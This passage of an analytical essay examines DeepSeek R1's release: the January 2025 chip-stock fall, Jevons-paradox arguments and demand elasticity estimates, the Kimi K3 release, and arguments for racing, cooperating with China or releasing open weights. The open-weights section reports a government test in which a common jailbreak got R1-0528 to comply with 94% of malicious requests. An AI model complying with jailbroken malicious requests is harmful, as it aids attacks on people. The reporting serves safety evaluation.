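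R1 can't help settle the value of *r*, because it shows neither how much research effort went into DeepSeek's methods nor how much of that effort AI supplied. Evidence from inside AI companies is more relevant. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Epoch read this as a sign that AI was making the programmers more productive. In July 2026 its researcher Phil Trammell argued that the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers.

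## Investors: less demand for chips, or more

Shareholders had to act on R1 before anyone had settled how much of a breakthrough it was. Between the close on Friday 24 January 2025 and the close on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's share price fell 17.0%, according to Taboga of the Bank of Italy. The SOX, an index of 30 chip companies and their suppliers, fell 9.1%. The sellers apparently expected cheaper AI to need fewer chips. That Monday, Microsoft's chief executive suggested that demand for cheaper AI would be so high that nobody could get enough of it.

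### Which shares fell

The Nasdaq 100, which is dominated by technology companies, lost 3.0%, and the broader S&P 500 lost 1.5%. But Meta rose 1.9%, Amazon 0.2% and China's Alibaba 2.9%.

Meta builds AI models and buys enormous numbers of chips, but its shares did not fall along with Nvidia's. Investors therefore seem to have believed that companies could now make the same AI with fewer chips, which would save Meta money at Nvidia's expense, rather than that AI as a whole was worth less. Taboga calls this news about the production function for AI, meaning how much computing it takes to get a given result. Many investors understood DeepSeek's $5.6 million as the full cost of a frontier model, which would mean that forecasts of Nvidia's sales were too high.

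The pattern has exceptions. Microsoft fell 2.1% and Alphabet 4.2%, although they buy chips too. Alphabet also sold its own AI models and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, so investors may have seen a cheap rival as a threat to both. But Amazon's shares barely moved, even though it had invested in Anthropic.

Taboga warns against treating any of these numbers as the effect of R1. He compares closing prices without adjusting for how the shares would have moved without the release. Company earnings reported in those days could have offset DeepSeek's effect as easily as added to it, so he does not accept the falls even as upper limits on that effect. The numbers also depend on the dates he chose. A window starting on the release date would have included a week of other news, and one ending later would have included the partial recovery that the Council on Foreign Relations noted that week.

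Investors may also have been unusually vulnerable to bad news. ING (2025), the Dutch bank, noted on the Monday that some surveys of professional investors had named the big American technology shares as the market's most crowded trade. When many funds hold the same shares and start selling together, the price can fall further than the news justifies. PYMNTS reported that Amodei found the drop in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

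### Why a fall in cost can raise demand

The reasoning of the investors who sold holds if the amount of AI people use is fixed, because a method that needs a quarter of the chips would then cut chip sales by three quarters.

The English economist William Stanley Jevons disputed this kind of reasoning about coal in 1865. Many people feared that Britain would run out of coal, and optimists expected better steam engines to stretch the supply. Jevons answered that better engines would make power cheaper, so factories would find more uses for it. The added use would offset part of the coal saved, and might even raise total consumption. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025), a column by an economist, stresses that total use of the input can rise or fall, and that calling this a paradox is misleading because nothing in it is contradictory.

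Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" on 27 January and predicted that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible. Microsoft had put tens of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure, so he had reason to want investors to believe this. According to Fortune (2025), Bank of America analysts made the same argument the next day and expected smarter, cheaper models to speed up adoption by businesses.

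Whether chip demand rises or falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly people respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is *e*, dividing the price by *k* multiplies the amount people use by *k* to the power *e*. Suppose a company needs 1,000 chips to supply its customers with 100 billion tokens a week. A new method then lets each chip produce four times as many tokens, and the company passes on the whole saving by cutting its price to a quarter.

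| Elasticity | Tokens used per week | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (use does not change) | 100 billion | 250 |
| 0.5 | 200 billion | 500 |
| 1 | 400 billion | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 800 billion | 2,000 |

The number of chips changes by a factor of 4 to the power (*e* − 1), so it grows only if the elasticity, *e*, is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, people use twice as much AI but Nvidia sells half as many chips. Nadella could therefore have been right that AI use would grow even if chip sales fell. On Microsoft's earnings call that week, he again spoke only about use, saying that lower token prices let people consume more, as quoted in RCR Wireless' *Bookmarks*.

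The example assumes that the price fell because each token needed fewer chips. If a company instead cuts its price by accepting a smaller profit, each token needs as many chips as before, and any increase in use requires more chips, whatever the elasticity. Erdil attributed most of the price gap between R1 and o1 to a difference in profit margins. To the extent that he was right, R1's price should have worried OpenAI's investors more than Nvidia's, but OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded.

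Demand for training compute is a separate question, because it comes from the laboratories rather than their customers. Amodei argued that laboratories put whatever they save into training smarter models, which would mean that their demand for training compute is very elastic.

### Measuring the elasticity

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity for language models using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models from competing suppliers. They looked at open-weight models that several companies host at different prices, so differences in model quality couldn't explain why customers preferred one host to another. Comparing price and use across different models would be misleading, because better models cost more and also attract more users.

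The simple comparison gave an elasticity of 0.55. Allowing for differences between models raised it to 1.08, and comparing hosts of the same model on the same day gave 1.11. In the example above, an elasticity of 1.11 would mean about 1,160 chips after the improvement instead of 1,000.

But these figures include customers who switch from one host to a cheaper one, which adds nothing to total use. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, probably below 1, so Demirer and colleagues read their results as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run. They left the long run open because companies may take years to decide how much AI to use. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, also found that overall demand responded weakly to price, except for some cheap, fast models that people started using for far more tasks.

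Investors in January 2025 did not have these estimates. Even with them, the answer would have depended on whether the short-run or the long-run elasticity mattered for Nvidia's sales over the next few years.

### Chip sales and AI use since then

Nvidia's revenue kept growing. The figures below come from Taboga and Nvidia, and those for the latest quarter come from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

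| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue, $ billion |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44 |
| July 2025 | 46.7 |
| April 2026 | 81.6 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 |

Data centres accounted for about 93% of the latest total. Nvidia's forecast for that quarter included no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, the market that the export rules affected most.

Use of AI grew much faster, at least on OpenRouter. Taboga estimated how many tokens passed through it in three separate weeks, and how many came from the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

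| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | The four American companies' closed models, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total use grew about 109-fold in eighteen months. The four companies lost most of their share in the first half of 2026, yet use of their closed models grew nearly 40-fold over the whole period. A cheap Chinese alternative did not shrink the market for American models on OpenRouter. However, OpenRouter was expanding quickly and its customers can switch models easily, so neither its growth rate nor its market shares describe the industry as a whole.

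Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures are hard to reconcile with the fear that chip demand was about to collapse, but they are weaker evidence that use grew because prices fell, as the Jevons paradox requires.

Factors other than price were also increasing use. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites analysts at the consultancy Bain, who found that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption rose 450%. That is 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price, or 2.75 times the spending. If price were the only cause, the elasticity would be about 2.5, more than twice the highest estimate by Demirer and colleagues. Bain attributed the increase mostly to better models. Companies moved to the newest ones instead of keeping the savings, and gave them longer tasks that used more tokens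 per request.

OpenRouter's prices are further evidence of this. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid there stayed roughly level during 2025, at about $1 per million tokens sent and $2 to $4 per million returned, while use grew about 14-fold in the year to January 2026. The price of any given level of ability was falling steeply, but customers mostly moved to better models instead of paying less. If that counts as a fall in price, Jevons' argument may still explain much of the growth. But a laboratory might have attracted some of the same customers by improving its models without making them any cheaper.

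### Were the sellers wrong?

Nvidia's later revenue shows that anyone who sold because they expected its sales to shrink by 2026 was wrong. It does not show that the price fall was a mistake, because a share price reflects a range of possible futures. Suppose investors had valued Nvidia at 100 and then came to see a 34% chance that weak demand for chips would make it worth only 50. The fair price would become

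0.66 × 100 + 0.34 × 50 = 83

which is the 17% fall that happened. A one-in-three risk fails to materialise two times out of three, so the good outcome is only mild evidence that investors had overestimated it. Nor did most of them need to expect a collapse to sell on the day.

Nvidia's revenue growth also doesn't show whether R1 raised or lowered demand for chips. The American companies' spending plans were already growing before January 2025, and those companies might have bought as many chips, or more, without R1. The growth shows only that any reduction R1 caused was small compared with the increase from other causes.

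### The Kimi K3 release

Investors faced a similar situation on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. Taboga measured how share prices changed between the close on 15 July and the close on 17 July.

| | R1, 24 to 27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
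| SOX chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount, but this time two other Chinese laboratories had the heaviest losses. Taboga attributes this to the cost of using K3. R1 had been about 27 times cheaper than o1. K3's price of $15 per million output tokens was less than a third of the $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. On this view, investors learned from K3 that there was another strong competitor, but little about how many chips AI needs.

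Zhipu (Z.ai) had the best open-weight model until K3 appeared, and MiniMax was also near the top. Neither has another large business. Goldman Sachs, quoted in The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026), attributed the fall in their share prices to worries about unstable pricing and about how long any Chinese laboratory could stay in front. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also run AI laboratories, but shares in Alibaba and Tencent barely fell, and Xiaomi's rose 3.9%. Taboga attributes this to their other businesses, such as cloud computing, phones and apps, which let them make money from any good model.

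There are other explanations for part of this pattern. According to Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, Alibaba and Tencent are also investors in Moonshot, so they shared in K3's success. Fortune (2026) reported that Zhipu's shares had risen more than 1,100% by mid-July and that its market value had at times passed $127 billion, although its revenue the year before was only $106 million. A company valued at about 1,200 times its revenue can lose a third of its value on modest news. The comparison with January 2025 is also incomplete, because Taboga has no share prices for Zhipu or MiniMax in that month, and they might have fallen after R1 as well.

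The falls in chip shares are even harder to attribute to K3. Van Doorn (2026), in *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July*, reported that the SOX doubled in the first half of 2026 and then lost 18.2% between the start of July and 17 July. It fell 5.8% in Taboga's window, so it had already fallen about 13% before K3 was public. Most of the 5.8% came on Thursday 16 July, when chip shares fell 4.3%. The Star's *Wall St ends lower as chip weakness offsets earnings* (2026) described that move as part of a run of daily swings. The index lost only 1.6% on Friday, as the news of K3 spread. The war between the United States and Iran was also pushing up oil prices that week.

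### Learning or different news

Nvidia's much smaller loss in July 2026 could mean that investors had learned from R1. They had watched chip sales grow for eighteen months while AI prices fell, so they had less reason to sell when another cheap Chinese model appeared. Ji and Pedone pointed out in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that the big technology companies had only increased their AI spending since the DeepSeek shock. But Steve Hou, head of research at the data company Silicon Data, told them that K3 could do more damage because much more money was now at stake.

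Choe (2026), in *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing*, an Associated Press report, gave almost the same explanation for the July falls as people had given for those of January 2025, that a cheap rival could reduce demand for chips. This explanation fitted Moonshot's K3 badly. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, said that running a model of its size well takes Nvidia racks costing $4 million to $6 million each. Within days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

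Meta's shares are better evidence that investors were reacting to different news. They rose after R1 but fell 5.2% after K3, when Alphabet's shares fell further than Nvidia's. That would make sense if investors saw R1 as a way for Meta to save on chips and K3 as competition for companies that had spent heavily on their own models. The earnings season and the wider fall in technology shares could also explain the difference.

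DeepSeek's release of V4 in April 2026 was a closer test of whether investors had learned from R1. Gordon described V4 as offering frontier-level performance at $0.87 per million output tokens, well below R1's $2.19. The news was much like that of January 2025, but by Gordon's account it shocked markets less. Investors may have accepted Nadella's argument by then, or they may have come to expect cheap models from DeepSeek, in which case V4 gave them little reason to change their forecasts.

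## Grounds to race, to cooperate or to open up

American politicians began commenting on DeepSeek on 27 January 2025, the day of the stock market fall, and had no more time than investors to check the facts. By March, people had used R1 to argue that the United States should race China harder, that the two countries should agree on safety rules, and that American companies should publish their models as DeepSeek had done. All three arguments rested on much the same observation, that a Chinese company was only months behind the American leaders. Their conclusions differed because each combined this observation with different claims.

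### Washington's first responses

Trump spoke that evening at a dinner for House Republicans in Florida. Meyer (2025) quoted his remark about a wake-up call in Fortune and described it as a truism. The official transcript on GovInfo, the government's document service, shows that Trump mostly welcomed the news but cautioned that nobody really knew whether the claims about DeepSeek's cheaper method were true. House Speaker Mike Johnson was harsher about China, according to the Axios headline *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025).

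The main parts of the administration's AI policy predated the shock. Trump had revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI the week before, and according to Meyer he had announced a privately funded $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure only days earlier. R1 gave officials a new reason for what they were already doing, and it prompted some new demands. Two days after the shock, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing that he was concerned about DeepSeek and suggested stronger export controls and higher tariffs on Chinese goods, according to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”*.

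Governments moved fastest against DeepSeek's app, which sends users' messages to servers in China. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January, and within days Texas, Taiwan and Australia had barred the app from government devices. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, with prison terms of up to 20 years. In early February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed keeping the app off federal devices. Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) gave security as the reason for the moves in Congress.

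The device bans were about where user data went and whether the Chinese government could demand it, so a much weaker Chinese chatbot with as many users would have raised the same problem. The bans did not restrict the downloadable weights, which people can run on their own computers without sending data to China. Hawley's bill went much further, since it could have made downloading the model a crime.

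J.D. Vance, the vice-president, gave the administration's fullest statement on AI at an international summit in Paris on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned other countries against cheap technology that authoritarian regimes subsidise and export. His examples were security cameras and 5G equipment, but his audience could easily have thought of DeepSeek as well.

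Much of Vance's speech did not depend on R1. He argued that large companies ask for safety rules to keep smaller competitors out, and how close China is has no bearing on whether that is true. He also acknowledged that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", so he was arguing about priorities and not claiming that the risks were imaginary.

### The argument for racing

OpenAI connected R1 to policy more explicitly in its 13 March 2025 response to the White House's request for ideas for a national AI plan. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, called R1 noteworthy "as a gauge of the state of this competition" and not for its abilities, which he rated at best equal to those of several American models. He concluded that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

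He then asked Congress to shield AI companies from state laws, arguing that states could enforce them against American companies more easily than against Chinese ones. State legislators had already proposed 781 such laws that year. He wanted American companies to keep the right to train on copyrighted material, arguing that Chinese companies would do so anyway. He also wanted the government to keep the three-tier AI Diffusion Rule but put many more countries in the top tier. One condition for data centres in those countries could be a ban on Chinese equipment and on Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks, which was narrower than a general ban on DeepSeek.

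These requests are hard to explain by R1 alone. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had derived or updated them from its Economic Blueprint, first published a week before R1 came out. He also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" without giving evidence, although High-Flyer had paid for the company's work. His claim that Chinese law could compel DeepSeek to hand over data was better supported.

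Amodei gave a more careful version of the argument for staying ahead, and he also hoped to use the lead to make AI safer. Put together from his essay, OpenAI's submission and the officials' speeches, the case for racing runs as follows:

1. Within a few years, AI will be powerful enough to decide which countries are strongest.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Whoever is ahead when such AI arrives may be able to stay ahead.
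4. The world would be much worse off if the Chinese government had that lead.
5. American policy can affect who gets it.
6. Therefore the United States should put staying ahead before most other aims in AI policy.

R1 is good evidence for the second premise. It is some evidence on the fifth, though people disagreed about what it showed. It provides almost no evidence on the other three, and Amodei did not claim that it did. He wrote that DeepSeek's releases had not changed his forecast of when extremely capable AI would arrive. His view of the competition had changed only a little, because he had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable laboratory for over a year.

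Amodei thought even a tie would be dangerous. If the United States and China had equally good AI, he wrote, China could probably put more talent and money into military uses, and its large industrial base might then help it take the lead. He therefore wanted a large American lead instead of hoping for a stable balance. He also said the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should share in the medical and scientific benefits.

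### How a short lead could become a lasting one

The argument depends most on the third premise, which Amodei based on the idea that AI can help build better AI. Suppose the leading country's models improve each year by as much as a tenfold increase in compute would improve them, and a rival follows the same path six months later. The leader then always has the equivalent of about three times the rival's compute (the square root of 10). If AI speeds up research until the yearly improvement matches a thousandfold increase in compute, the same six-month lead amounts to about 32 times the rival's compute.

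A lead that stays the same in months can therefore become much larger in capability, but the rival still reaches each level of capability six months later. The lead lasts only if the leader uses those six months to do something the rival cannot undo, such as gaining a decisive military advantage, or if the rival cannot reach those levels at all. Amodei's argument depends mostly on the second possibility, since he thought China would lack the millions of chips it needed.

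He hedged the claim in January 2025, writing that it was unclear whether a world with only American-led AI would last and that there was "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage. His company was more confident in Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper. It wrote that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead in AI, and that the United States might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper also warned that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. That warning is hard to reconcile with locking in a lead, unless the lead has to be defended indefinitely.

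The January 2025 essay also presented only two outcomes, an American-led "unipolar" world and one in which China has the most powerful AI too. 404 Media objected that American and Chinese AI dystopias "aren't really the only choices available to us." The objection is fair, but the argument for cooperation has to supply the other choices and explain how to reach them.

### If a lead lasts only months

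R1 appeared four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and some readers concluded that no company could stay ahead for long. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* argued in January that DeepSeek's speed showed "no lab, closed or open source, can maintain a real, enduring technological advantage". OpenAI's own submission partly supports this view. Lehane wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, so a rival with a tenth of the money could soon offer what the leaders offer today.

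The Diplomat concluded that "the real race has only just begun" and that clever engineering would win it. But if no lead lasts, it is unclear what the winner would gain. That premise instead supports the view that it is not worth giving up safety measures to move faster.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, made the fullest version of this second argument later in 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* accepts for the sake of argument that countries should care about winning, and examines whether dropping safety rules helps them win. Abiri thought it would help only if three claims were true, and he rejected all of them: that a burst of speed would produce a lasting lead, that the rules slowed companies down a great deal, and that being ahead without safeguards would make a country safer.

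On the first, he cited figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had narrowed from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On the second, he argued that clear rules can encourage investment because companies know what to expect. On the third, he argued that weaker safeguards would help hostile governments spread propaganda and small groups build biological weapons, and would tempt companies to release systems they cannot control. These harms would affect both countries, whichever won the race.

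The first claim is the best supported, but two models whose test scores differ by only 2% can be many months apart. Abiri's evidence also comes from a period in which AI did little of the research that improves AI, while Amodei was forecasting the period after that. The gaps of 2024 and 2025 therefore cannot refute his forecast, though they do show what usually happens without the mechanism he described. Abiri's second claim rests largely on studies of environmental rules, whose findings may or may not apply to AI.

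Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, was the most prominent safety researcher to comment in January and February 2025. He told the Guardian that DeepSeek's progress meant a closer race, which is usually bad for safety, because a company that thinks it is far ahead can be careful, while one that sees a rival close by has to speed up. In Paris, where he was presenting the first International AI Safety Report, he said DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", according to The Sun Malaysia. The economist Daron Acemoglu was also wary. He wrote in Project Syndicate that America's AI industry had arguably needed shaking up but that the episode raised difficult questions, and that everyone could end up better off if American companies and politicians learned the right lessons.

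In these comments, Bengio gives a reason to want a slower race but doesn't explain how to get one. Safety rules are easier to keep when leads are short, because nobody can gain much by breaking them, but short leads don't make two governments trust each other. Short leads could produce shared rules only if both countries also faced the same dangers, both recognized this, and each could check whether the other was keeping its promises.

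Diplomacy in those weeks had modest results. At the Paris summit, more than 60 countries, including China, signed a joint statement on AI that the United States refused to sign. Associated Press (2025) described a three-way rift in which the United States wanted few rules, Europe wanted many, and China was expanding AI through large state-backed companies. The statement included a pledge to promote access to AI, but it was not binding, so an American signature would have changed little in practice.

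### Whether a close rival makes cooperation harder

Amodei agreed with Bengio that a close race is bad for safety, but drew the opposite conclusion about what to do. In his February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States and China were level, it would be rational for each to keep pushing ahead. Legislators who wanted to restrict dangerous AI would be told that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down, and he thought this "absolutely correct". But with a two-year lead, he suggested, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead.

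The example only works with a larger lead than Amodei thought America had. He put V3 seven to ten months behind the best American models, so a company that spent six months on safety would have one to four months of its lead left. He therefore wanted export controls to widen the gap, because going faster, the other way to stay ahead, would use up the time he hoped to gain. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

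He was also doubtful about agreements with China. American companies can accept safety rules because the same law binds them all, but no authority stands above the United States and China. As he understood it, American officials had tried to discuss AI safety with China and met little interest. He still thought they should keep trying, and imagined treaties that might make things "10% safer". He thought only convincing evidence that AI threatened civilisation would achieve more, and told people who wanted a pause to concentrate on producing it.

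Anthropic kept this position in 2026, writing that safety talks with Chinese experts have the best prospects "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". As examples of what it feared from a close race, it noted that only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

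Those figures show that Chinese companies published little, but not that a larger American lead would make them publish more. A company that is far behind might cut more corners to catch up. During the Cold War, arms agreements came both with and without a large American lead. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963, when America had many more missiles. They did not agree to limit missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up and each side had something to gain from a limit on the other.

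The case for a large lead would be stronger with evidence that leaders use their lead to improve safety and that the country behind would negotiate instead of trying harder to catch up. The R1 release provided no evidence of either. OpenAI, the company furthest ahead at the time, responded to it by asking for relief from state laws, including those aimed at the safety of the most advanced models.

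### The open-source reading

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought R1 showed that open models were overtaking proprietary ones, and that people who saw China overtaking the United States were misreading it. DeepSeek had benefited from open research and open software, some of it from Meta, and others could now benefit from DeepSeek's work. Meta released its own Llama models openly, so LeCun's interpretation also favored his employer's strategy.

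In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Alex Rampell (2025) combined this with the argument for racing. He is a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, which invests in companies that build on AI models. American officials had worried that China would copy open American models, he argued, but now American companies were trying to use or copy an open Chinese one. He wrote that the Biden administration had tried to limit mathematics and code and had "ended up just limiting America's lead". He wanted America to respond with open innovation and light regulation.

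Rampell overstated what the Biden administration had done. Its 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and did not ban open models. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting them. The order did not keep American companies from releasing an open R1 first. V3's pre-training used about a thirtieth of the reporting threshold, so an American company could have trained and published the same model without filing a report under that rule.

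The Diplomat made a separate argument about influence, comparing a language model to a phone's operating system, on which other people build their products. If the best American models stayed closed, it argued, countries that wanted cheap, capable AI would build on Chinese ones. It also said Chinese models were already among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI partly agreed. Lehane called the choice between open and closed models a false one and said America needed both. OpenAI released open-weight models later that year.

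Three claims are combined here, and R1 supports them to different degrees. LeCun's claim that open models were overtaking closed ones was overstated, since R1 roughly matched o1 and was well behind the o3 preview OpenAI had already shown. The claim that openness speeds up progress has better support, because many teams reproduced parts of R1 within weeks. The claim about influence is a forecast of what customers and governments would choose.

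Amodei doubted that openness mattered much to customers. He told ChinaTalk that 80% to 90% of a competing model's effect on Anthropic's business came from its strength, and that whether anyone could download it was mostly "a red herring". Somebody still has to pay for the chips that run an open model. He also expected that companies releasing their models would often stop when they needed to make a profit. Anthropic saw signs of this in May 2026, when it wrote that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. Two months later Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 as an open-weight model.

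### The safety objection to open weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer refuse requests, watch for misuse or withdraw the model, as it could if it offered the model only through its own servers. Users can also retrain an open model until it no longer refuses anything. Anthropic objected to open weights on these grounds in its 2026 paper, noting that any state or group could then use the model for cyberattacks or to help make weapons.

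It cited a test of R1's updated version, R1-0528, by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past safeguards, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Open weights as such did not cause this difference, since DeepSeek could have trained its model to refuse more often, and a closed model with equally weak safeguards would have failed the same test. But with open weights, nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded.

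The danger of releasing a model openly depends on what the model can do. Amodei told ChinaTalk that open-weight models are "fine up to some certain scale", and his main concern was how powerful a model was, whether China got it through theft or through a release. He said that DeepSeek's model would produce information about biological weapons, but he did not think it was dangerous in this way yet. For someone who wants American technology to spread, there is more reason to release a stronger model but also more danger in doing so, and R1 does not settle which should matter more.

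### How Chinese officials and state media read it

At home, China's leaders treated DeepSeek as a success for Chinese technology. On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met the heads of leading private companies in Beijing, including Liang. The meeting was mainly a signal of support for private business after several years of pressure from regulators, so it is weak evidence about China's approach to AI. In April Xi spoke specifically about AI, telling the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China should be self-reliant in the technology and master the advanced chips and basic software behind it.

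R1 is weak support for self-reliance. Chinese engineers came close to the American leaders, but they did so using Nvidia H800s, so if anything R1 showed how useful foreign chips still were. Xi's conclusion makes more sense as a response to the export controls than as a lesson from DeepSeek's success.

For foreign audiences, official media presented Chinese AI as a gift to the world. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), an essay published on 13 July by the Communist Party's main newspaper, objected to analysts who called Chinese advances a new Sputnik moment. It argued that Sputnik came out of a military contest in which each bloc kept its best technology to itself. DeepSeek's research, it said, served civilian industry and broad access to technology, in keeping with an old Chinese preference for harmony over domination. The essay quoted Xi on rejecting the Cold War mentality,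 reported his view that AI is a public good for humanity, and complained that "arbitrary chip restrictions" widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

The comparison with the space race is partly fair, since DeepSeek published its weights and much of its method, while the Soviet Union did not publish its rocket designs. But the essay lists hypersonic systems, which have obvious military uses, among China's landmark achievements a few paragraphs before it contrasts Chinese innovation with Cold War rivalry. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese military was already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

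Then, in October 2026, China surprised users of its open models by proposing export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, reported anxiety among start-ups and research institutions abroad that depended on those models. She thought Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so. A government that can halt exports of a technology is treating it as a strategic asset, even if its newspapers call it a public good. The proposal doesn't prove that the earlier message was insincere, since DeepSeek itself decided to publish R1 and governments change their minds as a technology becomes more valuable. But the Diplomat's warning of January 2025 now looks stronger, because a supplier gains influence when its users would find it hard to switch.

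### Where the Sputnik comparison holds

Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", comparing the shock to the one the Soviet Union caused by launching the first artificial satellite on 4 October 1957. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and did little except beep over the radio, as Rampell recalled, but it shook the American belief that the United States was ahead. The US government responded by creating NASA the next year, and landed men on the moon in 1969. Andreessen was presumably hoping for a similar response to R1.

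People who called the release a "Sputnik moment" agreed that the comparison was inexact, and several thought it understated the event. Rampell argued that AI would be a "brain layer" for every kind of work, and that software can reach billions of people immediately, while rockets are slow and expensive to build. In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, the columnist Fareed Zakaria pointed out that few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's. DeepSeek was a private company that had done well, at low cost, in what he called the most important technology for the future.

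Huw Roberts argued the reverse in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. He took a Sputnik moment to mean that a rival has overtaken the United States, which DeepSeek had not done. Western companies already knew many of its techniques and could copy the rest and use them with more chips. He saw two ways a real Sputnik moment might happen. Chinese companies might put cheap AI to use throughout the economy while American companies concentrated on ever larger models. Americans would then notice slowly, without a single moment of shock. Or Chinese scientists might succeed with a different approach, such as AI modelled more closely on the brain.

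| | Sputnik, 1957 | R1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the rival | First to do it | Four months after OpenAI's preview of o1 |
| Who built it | A state programme | A private company owned by a hedge fund's founder |
| Access for the other side | None to the rocket's design | Weights and much of the method free to all |
| Immediate military meaning | The rocket that carried it could also carry a warhead to America | None that DeepSeek demonstrated |
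| American response | New public agency and spending | Private spending already planned; calls for fewer rules and tighter chip controls |

The Sputnik comparison holds best as a description of surprise. In both cases a rival's success was visible to people who could not judge the technology, and it upset a comfortable assumption. The comparison also holds in a way that the people who used it probably did not intend. The shock of Sputnik led to useful spending on science and education, but it also led many Americans to believe that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. By 1961 American intelligence had found that the United States was ahead in this "missile gap".

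A year after R1's release, Siegler wrote in *DeepSought* that it was a "Sputnik Moment" that "sputtered", though still an important lesson. His verdict is too harsh if the phrase means a surprise, but if it means that China had taken the lead, it was already wrong when Andreessen's admirers repeated it in January 2025.

### What each conclusion adds to R1

| Conclusion | What R1 contributes | What else must be true |
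|---|---|---|
| Race harder, with fewer rules | The American lead is months, not years | A short lead can become a lasting one, and safety rules cost enough time to lose it |
| Build a large lead, then spend it on safety | The lead is too small to spend | Policy can widen the gap, and the leader will actually slow down |
| Agree on safety rules with China | Leads do not last, so racing gains little | Both countries face the same dangers and can check each other's promises |
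| Release more American models openly | A strong open model came from China and spread quickly | Influence goes to whoever supplies the models, and the added danger is small |
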